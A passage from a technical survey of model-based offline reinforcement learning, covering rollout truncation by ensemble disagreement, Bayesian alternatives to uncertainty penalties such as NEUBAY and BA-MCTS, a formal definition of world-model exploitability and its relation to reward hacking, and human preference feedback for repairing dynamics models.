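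Sims and colleagues also acknowledge that dynamics models for the main offline benchmarks are highly accurate, which lets edge-of-reach effects dominate. RAVL's scores fit this, since a perfect model raised its average by only 2.2 points. Removing the dynamics penalty could be much riskier where models are worse, as in AntMaze, where they let the ant walk through walls. They suggest combining RAVL with a dynamics penalty in such environments but leave open how to balance the two.

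Someone who knew that a model was perfect could avoid the problem by simulating whole episodes. Sims and colleagues focus on a less obvious case, in which a model improves but the rollouts are kept short and the penalty coefficient stays the same. The penalty shrinks, and a user with only a dataset cannot safely find out that the old settings have stopped working.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* is the closest thing to an independent replication, though it tests the mechanism and does not repeat the experiment of replacing the learned model with the true simulator. It extends Sims and colleagues' analysis of error propagation and applies it to a different algorithm, which uses learned models and no penalty. Versions of that algorithm that cut rollouts short often scored near zero because they severely overestimated values, and longer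 rollouts reduced the overestimation.

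## 2022 to 2026: using disagreement to cut rollouts short or to average over models

When the models in an ensemble disagree, several different environments are still consistent with the data. A penalty makes the policy avoid the states and actions where those environments differ. A policy with memory could instead work out which environment it is in while it runs and adapt to it.

Ni, Derman and colleagues followed this idea in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. Their method, NEUBAY (short for "neutral Bayesian"), uses disagreement only to decide where to stop a rollout and does not penalise it. Many of its rollouts last hundreds of steps. NEUBAY set records on 7 of 33 datasets but did badly on much of the narrow data. Other researchers have used disagreement to make model training more efficient and to choose which predictions people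 should check.

### Maximising the average return

A worst-case method looks for the policy with the best return in the least favourable environment that fits the data. A Bayesian method maximises the average return instead:

$$\max_\pi \min_{m} J(\pi,m) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_\pi \mathbb E_{m\sim P(m\mid\mathcal D)}\big[J(\pi,m)\big].$$

Here $J(\pi,m)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in environment $m$, and $P(m\mid\mathcal D)$ is the posterior probability of $m$ given the data $\mathcal D$. In practice, an ensemble of $N$ models approximates the posterior, and each model gets a probability of $1/N$. Ni and colleagues credit Ghosh and colleagues with bringing this approach to offline learning in 2022. Ghosh and colleagues treated the identity of the true environment as a hidden part of the state that stays fixed during an episode, so the policy has to infer it from experience.

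Ni and colleagues illustrate the difference with a two-armed bandit, where an agent repeatedly chooses between two arms with unknown payoffs. Arm 0 pays 1 half the time. The dataset contains 1,000 pulls of arm 0 and none of arm 1, and the ensemble's disagreement is about ten times larger for arm 1 than for arm 0.

Suppose half the models predict that arm 1 pays 90% of the time, and the other half predict 10%. Over 100 pulls, always choosing arm 1 earns 90 or 10, an average of 50, which is no better than arm 0. An agent with a memory can try arm 1 five times and keep choosing it only if it usually pays. It then earns about 90 or 48, an average of 69.

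A penalty can remove this advantage. The models' predictions for arm 1 have a standard deviation of 0.4. Suppose the standard deviation for arm 0 is 0.04. With a penalty coefficient of 1.2, a pull of arm 1 is worth $0.9-0.48=0.42$ even in the favourable models, while a pull of arm 0 is worth $0.5-0.05=0.45$. The best policy in the penalised problem therefore never tries arm 1, so it gains nothing from having memory.

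The experiment gave the same result. With a large enough penalty, the agent always chose arm 0, whatever arm 1's true reward was. The agent without a penalty briefly tried arm 1 and then stayed with the better arm. It received slightly less reward than the penalised agent when arm 1 was worse, and clearly more when arm 1 was better. Ni and colleagues also prove that on some datasets the Bayesian policy beats the worst-case one by a definite margin. Their proof constructs an example and does not show how common such datasets are.

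Exploring does little harm in the bandit because the agent can always switch back, but the cart at point B gets only one attempt. Suppose 95 of 100 models predict that going fast docks the cart sooner, for a value of 1.1, and five predict that the cart tips over, for a value of 0. The average is 1.045, slightly above the value of 1 for going slow, so the Bayesian policy goes fast. If the five models are right, the agent finds out only when the cart tips over. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

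### Bayesian methods that brought the penalty back

Most Bayesian methods for offline learning have kept some form of pessimism. Even Ghosh and colleagues' own algorithm, APE-V, trains an ensemble of critics with SAC-N's pessimistic minimum and, according to Ni and colleagues, does not maintain a posterior over dynamics models. MAPLE trains a policy with memory in an ensemble of models, but limits rollouts to at most 20 steps and penalises uncertainty. CBOP, which scored 0 on AntMaze, uses a posterior to weight returns of different lengths and then takes a lower confidence bound.

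Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain why they kept a penalty. Their method, BA-MCTS, starts by giving every model the same weight. After each transition, it updates the weight $b_i$ of model $i$ according to how well that model predicted the next state and reward:

$$b_i' \propto b_i\,\hat P_i(s'\mid s,a)\,\hat R_i(r\mid s,a).$$

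For example, the five models predict that the cart will stop at 7, 9, 10, 11 and 13 metres, and each now also predicts noise with a standard deviation of 1 metre. If the cart stops at 10 metres, the middle model's weight rises from 20% to 45%. The models on either side of it get 27% each, and the outer two get 0.5% each.

BA-MCTS uses these weights in a tree search, which simulates many sequences of actions and spends more simulations on the promising ones. It then trains a policy on the results. Reweighting helps only if at least one model is accurate, and Chen and colleagues point out that in some regions no model may generalise well, since they all learned from the same data. They therefore subtract MOBILE's penalty, the standard deviation of the Bellman targets across models.

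Chen and colleagues report that BA-MCTS significantly outperforms earlier methods on the twelve D4RL locomotion datasets and on three simulated tasks in controlling a nuclear fusion reactor. Because BA-MCTS uses both reweighting and a penalty, it is hard to attribute the improvement to the Bayesian part alone. Neither the reweighting nor the penalty corrects an error that all the models share.

Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, build pessimism into the weights they use to average over models. For each state and action, their method, PhyB, selects the $k$ models that predict the lowest next-state values $q_i$ and weights them in proportion to $\exp(-q_i/\lambda)$. Suppose five models predict values of 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. With $k=3$ and $\lambda=0.5$, PhyB's weighted average is 0.41, compared with 0.76 for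 a plain average of all five.

The weights are only loosely Bayesian, because a model gains weight by predicting a low value, whereas in BA-MCTS it gains weight by predicting what the agent then observes. Lin and colleagues prove that PhyB's value estimates never fall as $k$ increases, so $k$ controls the amount of pessimism. They also call the estimate a strict lower bound on the true return if the ensemble contains the true model, but their theorem allows an overestimate of up to $\lambda\gamma\log k/(1-\gamma)$, which is zero only for $k=1$. In the example, the average of 0.41 would be too high if the model that predicts 0.2 were correct.

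### How NEUBAY works

NEUBAY drops the penalty and stays closer to the original Bayesian objective. It has four main steps.

1. Train 128 networks on the dataset and keep the 100 with the lowest error on held-out transitions.
2. Choose a recorded state at random, together with the history that led to it, and choose one of the 100 networks.
3. Run the current policy in that network until the episode ends or the ensemble's disagreement exceeds a threshold.
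4. Train the actor and critic on the recorded history and its simulated continuation. Both use a recurrent network, which gives them a memory of earlier steps.

MOPO may switch networks at every simulated step, but NEUBAY keeps the same one for a whole rollout because the policy can only learn to identify an environment that stays the same. The policy is not told which network is simulating the environment, so it has to perform well across all 100.

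The threshold in the main experiments is the ensemble's largest disagreement on any recorded state and action. If the five predicted stopping points have a standard deviation of 2 metres and the largest disagreement in the log is 0.5 metres, NEUBAY ends the rollout. A disagreement penalty would subtract $2\lambda$ and let the rollout continue, while MOReL's hard stop would assign the worst possible return. NEUBAY subtracts nothing and uses the critic's estimate of the return after the cut.

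Earlier methods had also cut rollouts short where disagreement was high, but they set a low maximum length as well. Ni and colleagues cite two offline examples, MOPP and TATU, which allowed at most 16 and 5 steps respectively. NEUBAY's only fixed limit is the episode length, up to 1,000 steps.

### Why a method without a penalty needs long rollouts

Cutting a rollout creates an edge-of-reach problem, because the critic may never train on the state after the cut. Ni and colleagues extend Sims and colleagues' analysis to policies with memory. If a rollout lasts $H$ steps and the critic's estimate at the end is wrong by $\epsilon$, the error at the start is at most

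$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\delta_j+\gamma^H\epsilon,$$

where the $\delta_j$ are the errors that remain after fitting the critic to its target at each step. A longer rollout gives the untrained final estimate less weight. A similar term appears in Chen and colleagues' theorem on tree search, where a discount factor raised to the search depth multiplies the error at the end of the search.

Longer rollouts also give the model more chances to be wrong, which this bound does not account for. The last column below assumes a 0.1% chance of a serious error at each simulated step, for illustration.

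| Rollout length | Weight of the final estimate, for γ = 0.99 | Chance of at least one serious model error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.5% |
| 64 | 0.53 | 6% |
| 512 | 0.006 | 40% |

If the critic overvalues the final state by 100, the resulting error in the value estimate at the start of the rollout is 95 for a 5-step rollout but only 0.6 for a 512-step rollout. However, 40% of the long rollouts would contain a serious model error. NEUBAY relies on the disagreement threshold to cut most of these rollouts short before the error occurs.

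It also uses layer normalisation in the dynamics models, which rescales a layer's $k$ outputs to a vector of fixed length $\sqrt k$. With final-layer weights $W$, a model can change the predicted state by at most $\sqrt k\,\|W\|$ per step, so the state can grow linearly but not exponentially. In a test on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, predicted states diverged after about ten steps without layer normalisation and stayed bounded with it, though bounded predictions can still be wrong.

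In the same test, the rank correlation between disagreement and model error was 0.80 with layer normalisation. That is a good result, but it comes from one dataset. A high correlation also does not rule out errors that all 100 models share, and neither cutting rollouts short based on disagreement nor penalising disagreement would catch those.

NEUBAY still includes some pessimism, because its critics' targets use the lower of the estimates from two critics drawn at random from ten. Ni and colleagues report that this plays a secondary role, and they do not count it as explicit conservatism because online methods also use it.

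### Seven records and some large losses

NEUBAY's average is lower than the best competing method's on all four groups of datasets. For Adroit and AntMaze, the comparison includes only other model-based methods.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 (VIPO) |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 (VIPO) |
| Adroit | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 (MoMo) |
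| AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 (LEQ) |

On individual datasets, NEUBAY set seven records, three of them statistically significant. The largest gains were on the cloned pen data, where the best score rose from 74.1 to 91.3, and on Walker2d's medium data, where it rose from 95.5 to 106.4. However, the Walker2d score has a standard deviation of 23.0 across six seeds. On the cloned hammer data, the best score rose from 5.0 to 14.4, which is still low. Three of the other records, on D4RL's replay and medium-expert data, beat the previous best by less than 2 points.

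NEUBAY's worst locomotion result was on Hopper's medium data, where it scored 54.2 and the best method scored 110.8. It also scored about zero on three Adroit datasets and two AntMaze datasets.

Ni and colleagues relate these differences to the quality and coverage of the data. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets with low-quality behaviour, 5 of 7 with medium-quality behaviour and moderate coverage, and only 3 of 15 with medium-quality behaviour and narrow coverage.

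This last result is unexpected given the bandit example, where the dataset is as narrow as possible. But the bandit has no dynamics to learn, and its ensemble included models close to the truth for arm 1. For a robot, narrow data may leave all 100 models wrong about what happens outside the data. In that case, averaging over the models does not help, and memory cannot help the policy identify an environment that is not in the ensemble.

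The next table shows Ni and colleagues' results from changing one part of NEUBAY at a time. The Adroit and AntMaze columns leave out the five datasets with scores near zero. A threshold at the 99th percentile stops a rollout when disagreement is higher than it is on 99% of the recorded data.

| Version | D4RL locomotion | NeoRL | Adroit | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEUBAY | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
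| 5 models instead of 100 | 65.9 | 59.8 | 32.6 | 28.8 |
| threshold at 99th percentile | 45.1 | 36.3 | 16.0 | 38.4 |
| threshold at 90th percentile | 22.5 | 16.7 | 1.9 | 32.7 |
| policy without memory | 75.8 | 66.8 | 36.4 | 1.3 |
| penalty, λ = 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| penalty, λ = 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |

Stricter thresholds hurt performance most, except on AntMaze. With the threshold at the 90th percentile, scores fell to 5 or below on 16 datasets, and the critic greatly overestimated the policies' returns. With the highest threshold, on nearly all tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the longest quarter of rollouts lasted at least a certain number of steps, which ranged from 64 to 512 depending on the dataset.

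The results for memory are weaker evidence for the Bayesian argument. Removing memory from the policy lowered the score by 4 points on D4RL's locomotion tasks and eliminated almost all of the score on AntMaze, but it slightly improved the score on NeoRL. NEUBAY's success on the locomotion tasks therefore seems to depend much more on long rollouts than on adapting during use.

A small penalty left the D4RL average almost unchanged, but the penalty's effect varied widely between datasets. With a coefficient suited to each dataset, Hopper's score rose from 54.2 to 105.8 on medium data and from 24.5 to 48.2 on random data. Using a penalty on only those two datasets would raise the D4RL average to about 86, above VIPO's 83.6. However, the two coefficients were different and would have been hard to choose from the data alone.

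Long rollouts also work with a penalty. Ni and colleagues describe a concurrent method, ADM-v2, that simulates full episodes of up to 1,000 steps and penalises uncertainty. Long rollouts helped it most when the penalty was strong, but very long ones could lower its performance when the penalty was weak. This supports cutting rollouts short adaptively when there is little or no penalty.

### Cutting rollouts while training the model

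Rollouts can also be part of training the dynamics model. The model predicts several steps ahead, feeding each prediction back in as input, and learns from the error at every step. Early in training, the later predictions are poor, so long rollouts waste computation and can give a misleading training signal.

In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) stop these training rollouts when disagreement gets too high. Their model has five output heads on a shared recurrent network. After a warm-up phase, they record the heads' disagreement at an early prediction step (the second, in their best configuration) and use that value as a fixed threshold. Each rollout lasts 4 to 32 steps. As the model improves, disagreement falls and the rollouts get longer without a hand-designed schedule.

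The table shows prediction errors for ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot, averaged over three seeds. RWM-U is an earlier method that Zymla and colleagues reimplemented.

| Training rollouts | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps | Total rollout steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 | 3,250 |
| 8 steps after warm-up | 0.274 | 0.458 | 1,090 |
| RWM-U | 0.321 | 0.419 | 4,800 |
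| adaptive | 0.288 | 0.389 | 924 |

The adaptive method's accuracy over 160 steps is a clearer advantage than the 72% saving over 32-step rollouts that Zymla and colleagues emphasise, because simply using 8 steps saves 66% and gives a lower error over 32 steps. Accuracy over 160 steps also matters more for training a policy on long rollouts.

The five heads share most of their weights, like the compute-saving critic ensembles that failed on AntMaze. Sharing weights is less risky here because the training data contains the correct next states. If the heads agree on a wrong prediction, the rollout continues, but the model still learns from its error, whereas a policy trained inside a finished model gets no such correction.

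Zymla and colleagues also tested their finished model in that harder setting by training policies in the model with a MOPO-style uncertainty penalty and PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. Without a sufficient penalty, the policies scored better in the learned model than in the simulator. Zymla and colleagues report that the penalty could close this gap, depending on its coefficient. Closing the gap makes the score in the learned model a better guide to performance, but it does not prove that the policy improved, since the gap also closes if that score falls to match the one in the simulator.

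### When is a model exploitable?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives model exploitation a formal definition based on how a model ranks policies. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ under the transition model $T$. Two transition models $T$ and $T'$ are exploitable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_T(\pi)>J_T(\pi') \qquad\text{and}\qquad J_{T'}(\pi')>J_{T'}(\pi).$$

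If $T$ is the true environment and $T'$ the learned model, this means that the policy with the higher return in $T'$ is the worse one in $T$. In the cart example, going slow has the higher return in reality, but going fast has the higher return under a model that predicts a quicker docking.

The definition does not depend on how accurate the predicted returns are. A model that predicts half the true return for every policy is not exploitable, because it still ranks the policies correctly. Even a very accurate model is exploitable if it ranks two policies with almost equal returns in the wrong order.

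The main result is that exploitation is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies. This result does not cover models that give every policy the same return or rank all policies exactly as the true environment does. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions and considers how small changes to the policy affect each return.

The gradient of a return is the direction of policy change that increases it fastest. If the gradients of the true and imagined returns do not point in exactly the same direction, some small change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other, so the policies before and after the change form an exploitable pair. An open set of policies, meaning one that contains all sufficiently small changes to each of its policies, therefore has no exploitable pairs only if the two gradients point in the same direction at every policy in the set. Because both returns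 are ratios of polynomials in the policy's action probabilities, this would imply that the two models rank all the policies in the set identically.

However, the exploitation can be tiny. If the two gradients have length 1 and differ by 1 degree, a small step almost at right angles to both can raise the imagined return by 0.0087 per unit of distance while lowering the true return by the same amount. This is exploitation under the theorem's definition, but a policy that follows the imagined gradient would still gain nearly as much true return as possible.

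Restricting the policies to a finite set may not help. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a counterexample to the most obvious sufficient conditions and leaves open whether any clean conditions exist.

### The link to reward hacking

The definition adapts an earlier one for reward hacking, in which a policy does well on an imperfect reward function but badly on the true objective. In model exploitation, the two rankings come from different transition models with the same reward, rather than from different reward functions in the same environment.

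Every case of model exploitation can be turned into a case of reward hacking. Let $F_\pi(s,a)$ be the discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ visits each state-action pair in the true environment. The return is then the inner product of the reward and $F_\pi$. For an exploitable pair in which $\pi$ is truly better than $\pi'$, define a new reward as $R'=F_{\pi'}-F_\pi$. Under this reward, the return of $\pi'$ exceeds that of $\pi$ by

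$$\langle R',F_{\pi'}-F_\pi\rangle=\|F_{\pi'}-F_\pi\|^2>0.$$

So $R'$ prefers the worse policy, just as the faulty model did.

The reverse does not always work. Suppose the true reward is 1 for choosing action $a_1$, the imperfect reward is 1 for choosing $a_2$, and one policy always chooses $a_1$ while another always chooses $a_2$. The two rewards rank the policies in opposite orders. But neither return depends on where an action leads, so no error in the transition model could have the same effect.

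### Do NEUBAY's long rollouts contradict the theorem?

NEUBAY's good scores are compatible with the theorem, which proves that a wrongly ordered pair of policies exists, but not that training will find such a pair or that the loss will be large. Averaging over 100 models does not avoid the problem in principle, because the average return can also rank two policies in the wrong order.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also introduces a relaxed notion, ε-exploitability, and derives a safe horizon within which it cannot occur. The derivation uses a tight form of the simulation lemma, a standard result that limits how much an error in the model can change a policy's return. The safe horizon only appears to conflict with NEUBAY's 512-step rollouts, because it concerns errors in the model, while NEUBAY uses long rollouts to reduce errors in the critic. Shorter rollouts can reduce model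 error and still make the critic's estimates worse, as NEUBAY's results with stricter thresholds suggest.

NEUBAY's theoretical guarantee is still weak. Ni and colleagues prove a simulation lemma that multiplies the model's average total variation error by $2r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, so the bound is about as loose as MOReL's. It is also vacuous for Gaussian models in D4RL's deterministic simulators. NEUBAY's threshold is therefore an empirical substitute for a safe horizon, and it relies on disagreement increasing before the model's errors become harmful.

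### Asking people where the model is wrong

Penalties and shorter rollouts leave a faulty model unchanged. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) uses disagreement to decide where to repair the model. It proposes showing people two simulated trajectories and asking which is more physically realistic. People can often spot an object passing through a wall, even if they could not perform the task.

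People have to choose the more realistic trajectory. If they chose the one that solves a maze better, they might reward a model for letting the agent take a shortcut through a wall.

Let $\ell(\sigma)$ be the log-probability that the model assigns to the transitions in a trajectory $\sigma$. The model's predicted probability that a person prefers $\sigma_0$ to $\sigma_1$ is

$$P(\sigma_0\succ\sigma_1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell(\sigma_0)-\ell(\sigma_1))}}.$$

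Suppose the model assigns a log-probability of −2 to a realistic trajectory and −1 to one that passes through a wall. It predicts a 27% chance that a person will prefer the realistic one. When the person prefers it, training makes its transitions more likely relative to those in the trajectory through the wall. RENEW starts more of its trajectories in states where the ensemble disagrees, and measures the disagreement again after each round of training.

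Each preference carries little information. Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained models from scratch on small puzzles, such as mazes and sliding tiles, without using disagreement to select the trajectories. They needed about a million preferences to match or beat the accuracy of models trained on 1,000 recorded transitions.

Repairing an existing model took far fewer preferences. Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained maze models on 500 transitions per ensemble member, then used 1,600 preferences to correct them. The table gives the percentage of transitions that the models predicted correctly, averaged over ten seeds.

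| Maze size | Before repair | Uniform selection | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

RENEW's lead over uniform selection shrinks from 6.8 points in the smallest maze to 1.7 in the largest. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, uniform selection made the pretrained model slightly worse, while RENEW reduced its error by about a third. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that training on uniformly selected trajectories can overwrite predictions that were already correct.

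In these experiments, a program rather than a person compared each trajectory with the true transitions and labelled the more accurate one as preferred, so the labels contained none of the mistakes that people would make. The experiments measured prediction errors but did not test whether a policy trained in the repaired model performed better.

RENEW is also least likely to show people the mistakes that all the models share. If every model predicts that the agent can pass through a wall, the disagreement there is low and RENEW will rarely start a trajectory nearby. A person would probably notice the error immediately if they saw it.
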